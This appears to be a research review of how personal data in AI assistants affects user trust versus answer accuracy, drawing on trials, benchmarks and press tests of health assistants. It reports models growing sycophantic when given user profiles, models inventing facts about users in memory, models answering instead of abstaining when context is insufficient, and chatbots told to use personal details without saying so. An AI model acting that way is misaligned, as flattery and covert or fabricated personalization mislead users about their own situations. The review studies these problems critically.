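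Healthy sleepers seem harder to influence with false feedback. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) told 54 of them that an algorithm would score their sleep diaries. After a week, each received an email with a score of either 92 or 22 out of 100, introduced by the words "Based on your data". The scores made no significant difference to how restless people's minds were at bedtime, or to the sleep they reported over the following week.

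This does not contradict the insomnia study, because Robson and colleagues measured sleep and bedtime worry, not how people felt during the day. They also sent only one score and did not ask whether anyone believed it. A healthy sleeper who gets 22 out of 100 might conclude that the algorithm is broken and trust their own sense of how they sleep, but the lack of an effect on sleep cannot establish that this happened.

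In a newer experiment, *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026) did ask about belief. They took cheek swabs from 76 people, mostly psychology students, and later gave them invented genetic results. One group was told that they had a high genetic risk of being very susceptible to stress, and another that their risk was low. A third group was told that their stress risk was low but their risk of type 2 diabetes was high. Everyone then did a mock job interview and a mental arithmetic test in front of two unresponsive judges.

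At the end, 84% agreed that the researchers had taken the swab to analyze their DNA for stress reactivity. Participants also rated how much they believed that they were genetically sensitive to stress and that they had a high genetic risk of diabetes, from 1 (don't agree at all) to 5 (strongly agree). Those with the high-stress result averaged 3.0 on stress sensitivity, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 in the other groups. Those with the diabetes result averaged 3.7 on diabetes risk, compared with 1.3 and 1.0.

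People accepted the false results to some extent, though they were lukewarm about the stress result. The higher figure for diabetes fits the idea that self-knowledge limits belief. Most people have some idea of how they cope with stress, and these participants had just been through a stressful interview, but nobody can feel a genetic risk of diabetes. But Vogel and colleagues did not compare the two figures directly, and the groups had only about 25 people each. As in the insomnia study, the feedback affected how people felt more than how their bodies responded. People with the high-stress result were more concerned and at times more restless, but their heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormones did not respond differently.

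Fake heartbeats are less useful as evidence, because researchers don't always present them as the person's own. In *Translation Effectiveness of Offset Heart Rate Biofeedback as a Mindless Intervention*, drinkers wore a wristband that vibrated 30% slower than their real heart rate. The researchers told them the vibration was for troubleshooting, so they had no claim about themselves to believe.

### What sham feedback leaves out

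When an assistant really uses someone's data, sham experiments can estimate only one part of the excess trust gain. Belief may rise because of the claim, and also because the answers themselves have changed. Meanwhile, accuracy may rise too. If the two effects on belief simply add up, then:

excess trust gain = effect of the claim on belief + effect of the changed answers on belief − rise in accuracy

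Suppose a sham experiment finds that the words "based on your data" add six points of belief to any answer. Suppose also that using the user's records makes the answers more accurate but, apart from the effect of those words, no more convincing. If accuracy rises by four points, belief rises two points more than accuracy. If accuracy rises by ten points, belief rises four points less. The sham result is six points in both cases, so it cannot show whether belief rises more than accuracy. Most of these studies could not even produce a percentage-point figure, because they used rating scales instead of asking participants to state probabilities.

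The effect of the changed answers is also hard to guess from generic text. A Barnum profile cannot contain last Tuesday's bedtime or the name of the user's doctor. Such details might expose an error or make a wrong conclusion more persuasive. Dickson and Kelly suggest, as an idea for future research, that one or two stunningly accurate statements could lead people to accept everything else. If everyone gets the same vague text, researchers also cannot measure discrimination, because there are no clearly right and wrong answers to tell apart.

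The setting also differs. Most of these participants heard the claim once, from a psychologist or researcher they had little reason to doubt, while someone who uses an assistant every day sees the claim repeatedly and has chances to notice if it is false. When Rahman and colleagues had an AI actually tailor its arguments to people's circumstances, participants felt more influenced by it, but the researchers detected no change in how participants rated the quality of its responses.

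## Controlled trials of personalized assistants

Online shops offered personalized advice long before chatbots did. In 2006, Komiak and Benbasat reported an experiment with two commercial recommendation agents, programs that help shoppers choose a product. The more personalized an agent seemed to shoppers, the more they trusted it and the more willing they were to use it. This was true of both cognitive trust (beliefs such as that the agent is competent and honest) and emotional trust (feeling comfortable relying on it). *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) also cites a 2024 study by Qin and colleagues in which personalization raised trust in AI-generated health advice.

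If the same holds for today's assistants, people should trust a language model more when it uses information about them. Four recent experiments tested this by comparing assistants that did and did not use such information, and none found a clear rise in trust.

### Ratings of the assistant

In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Each day had a topic, such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot:

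- The control version started afresh every day.
- The memory version received a running summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- The survey version received a profile based on a questionnaire about the person's personality, recent life events, hobbies, politics and values. The typical participant spent 26 minutes filling it in.

The two personalized versions had instructions to use these details without saying so. If a user liked quiet places, for instance, the chatbot was to suggest the library as a good, quiet spot without explaining how it had arrived at the idea. Participants learned which version they had used only after the study. The trial therefore tested the effect of using personal data when users had few cues that the chatbot was drawing on it. Even so, on a seven-point scale of how personalized the chatbot seemed, the memory group's ratings were 0.80 points higher than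 the control group's, and the survey group's were 0.94 points higher.

But they did not rate the chatbot as more competent. After the first session, the memory group's competence ratings were 0.04 standard deviations below the control group's, and the survey group's were 0.01 above. The memory group's first rating means little, because there were no earlier conversations to remember. Later sessions are a better test, and the memory group's ratings did not rise detectably faster over them. Perceived competence rose by about 0.15 standard deviations per session whichever version people used.

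Perceived usefulness followed the same pattern. It rose by 0.12 standard deviations per session in the control group. Memory added 0.03 per session and the survey profile added 0.02, but neither increase was distinguishable from zero. Memory may have had a small benefit that this trial could not confirm, because an extra 0.03 per session would add up to 0.12 by the fifth day, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of 0.30 or more.

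The trial had no general trust questionnaire. The closest measure was a question about how comfortable people would be asking the chatbot for advice on personal issues, and personalization did not change the answers. It also did not make the chatbot seem creepier, which counts against the idea that personal data puts people off. The one hint in favor of that idea was that, after the five days, both personalized groups agreed slightly less than the control group that it is acceptable to seek advice from AI.

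A larger and longer trial gives more confidence that the effect of memory on ratings is small. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 adults in the UK signed up to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half had a version with memory. The researchers also varied how sociable the chatbot was and whether people discussed personal matters or government policy.

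Participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was from 0 to 100 after every conversation, which produced 37,556 ratings of each quality. Memory had no detectable effect on any of the three. The trial was large enough to detect fairly small differences, such as the 5.4-point gap in likeability between the sociable versions and the less likeable distant ones. Participants also noticed the memory. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember their previous conversations, people with the memory version gave an average of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others.

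Memory made the chatbot seem more like a person but not more helpful. People saw it as slightly more like a friend than a tool, by 3.0 points out of 100, and AI assistants seemed 4.5 points more conscious to them. Helpfulness is different from trust, though, because someone can find an assistant helpful and still check everything it tells them.

Yazan and colleagues measured trust directly, and their assistant openly used personal information. They asked 407 people in the UK for their occupation or field of study and their hobbies. Participants then read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Each participant decided whether to approve this budget, then discussed it with an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

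The experiment had a 2 × 2 design, in which the researchers independently varied the assistant's tone and its style of explanation to create four versions. The tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis. The explanation was either plain or framed in the participant's background. For a participant with a background in nursing, for example, the framed versions said they would base the explanation on that background, then used analogies and terms from nursing. The underlying arguments were the same in all four versions.

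Participants noticed the framing. Their agreement that the assistant had used their background averaged 5.63 on a seven-point scale with the framing and 3.87 without it. But trust did not rise. Emotional trust was about 0.13 points lower with the framing, with a margin of error from roughly 0.44 points lower to 0.17 higher. "Competent trust" was about 0.20 points lower. Neither difference was significant. The study measured competent trust by asking whether the assistant was unbiased, was honest and had integrity. Someone could answer yes to all three questions and still think the assistant was mistaken, so even this study did not measure perceived accuracy.

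### Following the advice

Reliance can change even when trust ratings do not. After each session, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they would act on the advice they had received that day. Their answers, which measure stated intention rather than action, showed one of the clearest differences in the trial. After the first session, the memory group scored 0.34 points lower than the control group on a seven-point scale, and the survey group scored 0.39 points lower.

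Different chatbot instructions may explain the gap between the memory group and the control group, as the researchers point out in a footnote. The memory group's instructions described the chatbot as a personalized assistant and told it that very few of its responses should be generic. They also told it to match the user's emotional intensity and not to catastrophize, which the control version's instructions did not mention. Resistance to advice from a chatbot that seems to know too much about the user cannot explain the memory group's result, because its chatbot had no memories yet.

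The survey version had the same general instructions plus a real profile. Its users scored only 0.05 points below the memory group, so the profile probably accounts for little of the drop. Telling a model to personalize can change its advice even when it has nothing to personalize with, so a good control group in such a trial would get the same instructions with an empty or irrelevant profile.

Advice uptake rose over the week in every group, and fastest in the survey group. By the fifth day, however, the fitted trends for both personalized groups were below the control group's, by about 0.2 points for the survey group and 0.25 points for the memory group. These results show no sign that personal data made people more willing to act on advice.

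On the last day, participants did a task that had right and wrong answers. They listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip, and the researchers promised them 10 cents per valid use and a $2 bonus if every use was valid. Participants could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant and copy any they liked. Ten were sensible, such as resetting a router. The researchers classed the other ten as impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread, and measured overreliance by the number of impossible suggestions participants copied.

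The memory group copied 0.12 more impossible suggestions on average than the control group, and the survey group copied 0.17 more. Neither difference was significant. The margins of error are about 0.4 in each direction, so a large rise in overreliance is unlikely, but the trial could have missed a rise of half a suggestion per person.

The memory group also copied an average of 0.48 more of the sensible suggestions than the control group (0.17 standard deviations). If memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about one test in 37. The researchers made many such comparisons and did not correct the exploratory ones, including this one, for multiple testing, so the result needs replication. If the effect is real, it could be good news, since appropriate reliance means following more good suggestions without following many more bad ones. But the researchers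 did not report testing whether memory raised acceptance of the sensible suggestions more than acceptance of the impossible ones.

The paperclip task has other limits. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and showed everyone the same ones, so no personal data went into them. The task therefore tests whether five days with a personalized chatbot makes people more accepting of generic suggestions afterwards, not whether they accept errors about themselves. The answer key also lists a replacement compass needle as an impossible use, which is debatable because a straightened, magnetized steel paperclip can work as one.

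Yazan and colleagues found that participants relied heavily on the assistant, regardless of personal framing. Of the people who had first approved the experts' budget, 57% rejected it after talking to the assistant. With the neutral assistant, the share was 60% for the plain version and 54% for the version that used the participant's background. With the warm assistant, the shares were 58% for the plain version and 56% for the version that used the participant's background. These differences were well within what chance would produce.

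Framing did affect persuasion, which the researchers measured as the fall in people's confidence in the experts on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts |
|---|---|
| Neutral, plain | 11.5 points |
| Neutral, framed in the user's background | 4.4 points |
| Warm, plain | 4.0 points |
| Warm, framed in the user's background | 8.2 points |

Personal framing made the assistant less persuasive when its tone was neutral. When the tone was warm, the framing seemed to help, but the difference was not significant. Averaged over both tones, it had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that analogies about someone's job may have diluted the argument, because they added about 21 words per answer but no information about the budget. Announcing the personal framing may also have made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade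 them. The experiment did not test either explanation.

Larger trials of political persuasion also had mixed results. Yazan and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans when it had personal information about its audience. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested personalization in a study of 77,000 people and found little benefit. Yazan and colleagues call it ineffective in that study, while Akbulut and colleagues describe its effect as small compared with those of model choice, training and rhetorical strategy. Lin and colleagues (2025) got conflicting results within one project. Personalization looked like the most effective strategy in an after-the-fact analysis of their first three experiments, but they found no significant difference in a fourth experiment, which included a control group without personalization. The studies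 also used different personal information, from demographics to political preferences, which may explain some of the differences in results.

### Comparing trust with the quality of decisions

The flood barrier experiment shows that people followed the assistant, but not whether they were wrong to do so. Yazan and colleagues deliberately wrote both the experts' assessment and the assistant's arguments as opinions about a fictional city, so there was no correct answer against which to measure a calibration gap. The 57% who changed their minds would have been well advised if the budget really had been too high, but overrelying on the assistant if the experts had been right.

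All four versions used the same arguments, so if framing had raised trust, the rise would have had no good reason behind it. No such rise appeared. The experiment could not show whether people trusted the assistant too much or too little to begin with.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing trust with accuracy. Participants played an investor whose preferences they had read about, such as someone who wants steady income from established companies. An AI adviser interviewed them about those preferences. They then discussed four stocks with it, one at a time, and ranked the stocks. A financial expert had already scored how well each stock suited each investor, so the researchers could check the participants' rankings against a correct one.

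Each participant used two advisers in random order, playing a different investor with each. Only the personalized adviser used what it had learned in the interview. The analysis covered 29 people.

| Outcome | Plain adviser | Personalized adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the expert's ranking (from −1 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| "The advisor understands my needs" (out of 7) | 5.76 | 5.72 |
| Emotional trust (out of 7) | 5.10 | 5.24 |
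| Trust in competence (out of 7) | 5.69 | 5.69 |
| Provides the financial knowledge needed (out of 7) | 5.52 | 5.97 |

A random ranking would have an average correlation of 0 with the expert's. Participants did only a little better than that with the plain adviser and somewhat better with the personalized one, but the overall difference between the advisers was not significant. They trusted the two about equally. Only one of the seven ratings, for financial knowledge, differed significantly, and with that many questions it could be a chance result. If anything, personal data improved decisions more than they raised trust.

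Participants made the rankings themselves, so the results depended on how well they understood and used the advice as well as on its quality, and don't directly measure the advisers' accuracy. The two outcomes also use different scales, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful difference.

The results were worse when the interview went badly. When the personalized adviser had picked up most of the investor's preferences, participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.48 with the expert's, significantly better than with the plain adviser. When it had not, the correlation was −0.23, so participants tended to prefer the less suitable stocks. Bad interviews were most common with the risk-taking investor, whose preferences some participants misunderstood, so the poor rankings may reflect a role that was harder to play as well as bad advice.

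Participants whose interviews failed do not seem to have trusted the adviser much less. Judging from the published averages, there were about eight of them, and they gave both the personalized and the plain adviser about 5.0 out of 7 for emotional trust. They rated the personalized adviser about half a point lower for understanding their needs, which suggests that some of them noticed a problem. Eight people are far too few to settle the matter, but a larger study of the same question would be useful, because users most need to be suspicious when their profile is wrong.

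The plain adviser also interviewed participants but ignored their answers, so its service looked personalized to them, which makes it close to sham feedback. This may be why people thought that both advisers understood them equally well. The experiment therefore shows the effect of using people's data when the assistant appears personalized either way. It does not show how much that appearance itself raised trust, because every group was interviewed.

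Takayanagi and colleagues changed people's attitudes more by varying the adviser's personality. A separate group of 31 people compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one, both personalized. Their rankings matched the expert's less well with the extroverted adviser (0.12 versus 0.26), yet they were more willing to use it again. Among those whose interviews had gone well with both advisers, emotional trust was also higher for the extroverted one (5.24 versus 4.71). The extroverted adviser tended to talk up a stock's strengths and skip over serious drawbacks.

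### Why the findings differ

| Study | Personal data used | What users could tell | Correct answer available? | Effect on trust | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Past chats or a survey profile | The chatbot did not announce it, but users noticed | Only in the paperclip task | None detected on competence, usefulness or comfort asking for advice | No detectable rise in overreliance; possibly more good suggestions accepted |
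| Kirk and colleagues | Past chats | Users noticed the memory | No | None detected on helpfulness | No test with right and wrong advice |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job or studies, and hobbies | The researchers and the assistant both told them | No | None detected | None detected |
| Takayanagi and colleagues | An assigned investor's preferences, from an interview | Both advisers held the interview | Yes, an expert's ranking | None detected | Decisions improved when the interview went well |

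Komiak and Benbasat's older experiment linked trust to perceived personalization, which is how personal a service seems to the user, while the newer ones varied actual personalization, which is what the system does with personal data. Their results therefore don't necessarily conflict. Perceived personalization can rise without any change in actual personalization. Kirk and colleagues found that sociable chatbots seemed 13.2 points more personalized than distant ones, even to people whose chatbot had no memory. If friendliness makes an assistant seem both more personal and more trustworthy, perceived personalization and trust will rise together even if neither causes the other. People who already trust an assistant may also be quicker to say that it understands them.

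This probably explains part of the older link. The newer studies separate the two ideas, and in three of them, using personal data also clearly raised perceived personalization without changing measures of trust or helpfulness. Yazan and colleagues raised perceived personalization by almost 1.8 points out of seven. Given their margin of error, and assuming that the framing affected trust only by making the assistant seem more personal, each extra point added at most about 0.1 points of emotional trust. That assumption may be wrong, because the framing could have gained some trust by seeming personal and lost it by seeming forced.

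The studies also differ in whether the assistant gave people what they already wanted. A good shopping agent recommends products that match the customer's stated preferences, and the customer can see the match. Yazan and colleagues note that personalization raised trust in earlier work when the assistant matched the user's preferences or expressed the user's opinions, as it did in a 2026 experiment by Eder, Lechner and Jakesch. The assistant in Yazan and colleagues' own study changed only its examples and vocabulary. It had no access to the participant's decision, so it could not tailor its answers to agree with it.

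Two other experiments that they cite suggest that matching what people care about works better than matching how they talk. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) matched an AI's explanations to the criteria that users themselves cared about, and agreement with its advice rose in two of three tasks. In a 2025 experiment by Basoah and colleagues, participants relied less on an AI when it imitated the way their own social group speaks. The stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues also fits this pattern, since its tailoring drew on people's values.

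The financial adviser study is a partial exception, because the personalized adviser matched its advice to the investor's preferences and still did not detectably raise trust. But the investor was invented. People investing their own savings might be more pleased to hear that a stock suits them, and quicker to notice if it does not.

Whether agreement justifies trust depends on the question. An agent that recommends a light laptop to a shopper who wants one has given a better answer, but an assistant that repeats a user's belief that a food allergy causes their headaches has not shown that the belief is true. A user's profile can make a model more prone to this second kind of agreement, known as sycophancy. When personalization raises trust in a trial, researchers therefore need to check whether the answers improved or only became more agreeable.

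The control assistants may also have been personal enough already. Someone who spends 15 minutes telling a chatbot about an argument with their sister gets advice about that argument, with or without a stored profile. Older recommendation agents had only users' answers to their questions, so extra personalization could make a more visible difference. If so, memory should raise trust mainly when users would otherwise have to repeat themselves, or when the answer depends on something they have forgotten or never knew.

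None of the four experiments tested that last case. Their assistants worked from things people had typed, said or read about, not from a year of emails or a month of heart rate readings. Akbulut and colleagues caution that email archives, browsing history or calendars might have different effects. They also had their chatbot use only what people had stated, without inferring more. An assistant that infers a sleep problem from watch data makes a claim its user may be unable to check, so a finding that memory does not make relationship advice seem more competent may not apply to it.

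## Tests of whether personal data make answers more correct

In the trials above, trust mostly stayed flat when assistants used personal data. Whether that is a good result depends on how the data changed accuracy. Users gave the assistant too little credit if the data made its answers much more accurate. But if the data made the answers less accurate, trust should have fallen, so flat trust would mean that trust rose relative to accuracy.

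### One question from sensor to answer

In early 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, connected years of Apple Watch data to ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data* describes how he then asked both about his heart and requested a grade from A to F for his cardiovascular health over the past decade.

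Answering a question like this takes five steps, any of which can fail. A device or person records the data, and the system indexes them, meaning it imports and stores them in searchable form. It then retrieves the relevant records, interprets them and writes an answer.

Personal data may be wrong when it is first recorded. ChatGPT relied heavily on VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. Measuring it properly takes a treadmill and a mask, and the watch only estimates it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which ran Fowler's account, reports that independent researchers found these estimates can run low, by an average of 13%. Text memories can also be wrong from the start. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes language models that make up facts about a user and store them in the user's profile.

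An assistant can't index records it never receives. *My First 72 Hours With OpenAI’s New Health GPT*, from The Liz Army, describes an early user's attempt to connect records from three health systems to OpenAI's health feature. One synced, one showed an error and one stayed stuck on "retrieving data". If the user's heart tests were in either of the two that failed to sync, the assistant would have to grade the user's heart health without them.

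Retrieval can return an outdated record. A search for cholesterol results matches a test from 2019 just as well as last month's, so the system also has to determine which one still applies. Profiles that a model writes for itself may be especially likely to become outdated, since *The Personalization Mirage* found that the models that gathered the most information about users almost never revised their earlier conclusions.

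The assistant may misread a trend when the user changes watches. According to Cult of Mac, ChatGPT flagged a rise in Fowler's resting heart rate without considering that newer Apple Watch models may track it differently. A watch that always reads 13% low would distort the grade but still show whether fitness was rising or falling, whereas a new watch can create a false trend.

Finally, the assistant can slant its answer toward what the user already believes. If someone has often complained that doctors exaggerate small risks, the assistant might find a worrying trend and play it down.

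If each of five steps went right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would go right only 77% of the time.

### Facts that only the records contain

Personal data helps most with questions that nobody could answer without it. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) tested seven kinds of memory in Luke, an AI diary companion built on GPT-4.1 mini. They ranged from a summary of earlier conversations to the full transcript, and each was tested on existing sets of questions about what people had said in long dialogues. The model got 19.7% right with the summary alone, which already gave it some memory, and 70.1% with the full transcript.

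This gain was much smaller in ordinary conversation. Forty people wrote to Luke over four months, and the researchers collected 72 moments when someone referred to an earlier conversation or tested Luke's memory. With the full transcript, the model correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the facts involved, but its natural replies mentioned only 7.9% of those facts. When one user planned to relax with music Luke had recommended, the model called this "a perfect way to unwind" but named none of the artists, although it could list them when asked.

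A good reply need not recite every fact, so the 7.9% figure exaggerates the problem. But only 22.2% of replies passed even a looser test of whether they showed any memory of the topic. People also didn't rate their sessions as more satisfying when Luke had more memory. Satisfaction is different from trust, but users can hardly credit an assistant for knowledge it doesn't show.

*Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of synthetic users and found a similar gap. The systems often recalled a preference when asked about it but failed to act on it. Preferences about health and emotions were among the hardest for the systems.

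Memory may help even less with preferences about the assistant's own behavior, such as whether it should ask before sending a message. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four memory systems, each with four language models. Four simulated users, based on characters from two television comedies, revealed their preferences through their reactions over 99 sessions. Systems that retrieved passages from past conversations chose the right behavior no more often than an assistant with no memory. A system that kept its notes in files did better, but it also applied preferences in the wrong contexts. For example, someone who lets an assistant act alone at work may still want to approve a message to their family.

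### Inferences about the user

The fairest comparison uses questions about the user that an assistant can attempt with or without the user's records, such as whether a student tends to stay up late.

*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the best recent test. Forty-two people logged their meals, work, shopping, entertainment and other activities for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers then had 54 models, including several from the GPT-6 and Claude 5 generations, predict those answers.

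| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 34.8% |
| The daily log | 47.2% |
| The daily log and a written profile | about 50.7% |

Without any records, the models scored above the 25% expected from random guessing, so they had some general information about people. The log added about 12 points, and the best model reached 55.0% with it. In a further test, the models also received a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers, which a real assistant would not have. Even then, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 73.2% right.

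About half of the events in the logs were synthetic. The researchers used a language model to fill gaps in the real logs and to add some events that hinted at the person's preferences. Without the synthetic events, accuracy fell by 2 to 11 points in the four models they checked, so real logs alone may add considerably less than 12 points. The test could also understate the gain, because its answer key consists of what people said about themselves. If a log shows that someone rarely cooks but that person claims to love cooking, a model that relies on the log is marked wrong.

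The relevance of the records mattered more than their number. When the researchers removed entertainment from the logs, three versions of GPT-5 scored 11 to 14 points lower on questions about leisure. This fits Heuer's argument that new information improves a judgment when it concerns a factor that matters.

Models also struggle to track changes over time. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, October 2026) tested leading lower-cost models on 18,261 invented fragments of app data from 100 fictional people. The models scored below 60% on tracking changes, inferring broader patterns and judging which actions a user's constraints allow. They answered fewer than 10% of the test cases correctly in all three attempts, so a user who gets a correct answer once cannot count on getting it again from the same records.

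### When the records are not enough

An assistant that lacks the necessary record should say so. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied what models do instead. The paper calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Similarly, a two-year-old prescription is not sufficient to say what a user takes today.

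The researchers used public question sets, not personal records. Retrieval improved overall accuracy but made the models less likely to decline to answer.

| Model (2024) | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Answering more often is an improvement when the passages contain the answer, but when they didn't, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may make a model more confident, which would resemble what happened to Oskamp's judges.

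But a strict rule against answering without sufficient context would also block some correct answers. The leading models were right in 35% to 62% of the cases with insufficient context, partly by guessing and partly by using what they already knew. When the researchers combined a check for sufficient context with the model's own confidence, the share of given answers that were correct rose by 2% to 10%. All of these models are now old, so the rates in the table may not hold for current assistants.

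Accuracy is also harder to measure when personal records lead an assistant to decline fewer questions. Suppose an assistant without records answers 40 of 100 questions, gets 20 right and declines the other 60. With records, it answers 90 and gets 50 right. The share of all questions it answers correctly rises from 20% to 50%, but the share of its answers that are correct rises only from 50% to about 56%, and the number of wrong answers doubles from 20 to 40. Users see the answers, so their estimate of how often those answers are right should rise by only about 6 points. A study of personal grounding needs to report both percentages.

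Legal research tools can still make many errors when they search a professional database. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial tools and GPT-4 without retrieval on about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33% and Lexis+ AI on 17%.

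Tools that hallucinated less did not always give more good answers. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, complete answers 65% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-4, but Westlaw's tool did so only 42% of the time because more of its answers were incomplete. These 2024 tests are only a rough guide to what retrieval contributes, because the tools also differed from GPT-4 in other ways. The results also may not apply to personal files, which few people maintain as carefully as publishers maintain legal databases.

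### General questions

Many questions have the same answer for everyone. The answer to a multiplication problem doesn't depend on the user's job, so personal data can't help with it, though they might lead the model to a wrong answer.

Wang, Wu and colleagues measured this distraction in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). They rewrote questions from three standard tests of school mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge to sound like something a user might ask. They then gave the models a profile with details such as the user's age, job, health and mood. In their August 2026 results, accuracy fell by up to 4.3% for the three models they compared, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models sometimes worked irrelevant details about the user into an explanation or turned a factual answer into personal advice.

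The profile caused most of the irrelevant personalization. On a scale where 100 means a response contains no needless personal references, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0 with a profile but 99.6 with passages retrieved from past conversations. GPT-5.4 mini scored 97.3 with a profile. Much of this problem seems easy to fix. When Wang and colleagues told Claude Haiku 4.5 to consider first whether it needed the personal information, its score with both the profile and the retrieved passages rose from 15.6 to 91.0.

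Personal history can reduce accuracy more when it resembles the question. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models released in 2024 on factual questions chosen because they were close in topic to a user's past chats but could not be answered from them. When the system retrieved passages from those chats, Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.8% of the questions correctly, and two Qwen2.5 models answered 30.0% and 40.4%. Adding a detector that removed the chats' influence whenever it seemed likely to cause an error raised accuracy to about 81% in all three models.

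This test is closer to a worst case than to everyday use. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose confusing questions and told the models to answer from the relevant chat history, even though it did not contain the answers. A model that follows this instruction will often fail. A product that lets the model ignore irrelevant history should do better.

The same caution applies to their simulation of learning, in which small language models played students and larger ones played teachers. Students of personalized teachers gave an average of 10.5% fewer correct answers afterward. But the researchers told the personalized teachers to answer concisely from the chat history, and the standard teachers to explain everything step by step to a beginner. The standard teachers' better explanations might account for some or all of the difference.

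### Answers that agree with the user

An assistant can also use personal data to infer what the user would like to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Thirty-eight US college students sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that each narrator was in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the narrator was in the wrong.

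Each model responded with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile that summarized those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic responses with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
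| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Personal context did not make GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, more sycophantic. For three of the others, a short profile did much more harm than the full conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information. The trial by Akbulut and colleagues was consistent with this.

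Some of the effect does not depend on information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro nine points more, when given unrelated computer-generated conversations. The scoring is also imperfect, since the language model that judged the responses agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

In a second test, the students rated how closely explanations of government policy matched their own politics. The match improved only when the model had worked out a student's views from the conversations. More data could therefore make this matching more common, because the model would have more evidence of the user's views. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of the responses they tested switched to the opposite side. If a question has one right answer, a model that gives opposite answers to two users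 must be wrong for one of them.

A description of the user can make a model more or less compliant, depending on the task. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* reports that when nine models gave personal advice, such a description made them more likely to challenge how the user had framed the problem. In debates, it made them more open to the user's position. The researchers also asked the models law and philosophy questions after stating that the user strongly believed a particular wrong answer. The stated belief led to the errors, and adding a description of the user did not systematically make them worse. On factual questions, a belief stated in the current message may therefore affect accuracy more than background information about the user.

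### Assistants connected to health records

Accuracy gains matter most in health, where the evidence is thinnest. Fowler's test did vary the data. ChatGPT Health gave him an F based on his watch data alone and a D after he connected the medical records from his doctor's office. The test can't show that the extra records made the grade more accurate. Eric Topol, a cardiologist whom Fowler consulted, called the assessment "baseless". Cult of Mac adds that the scores changed when Fowler repeated the question, so the grade might have risen from F to D without the new records.

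ChatGPT also based much of its verdict on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, even though it had better data, including Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude suggested a lipid panel, the blood test that Fowler's doctor ordered to assess his heart.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, February 2026) reports a larger test of triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. According to Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, the assistant failed to direct users to medical attention in more than half of emergency cases, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. This is a serious failure, but the figure is an overall error rate, so it does not show whether connecting a patient's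 records would have helped.

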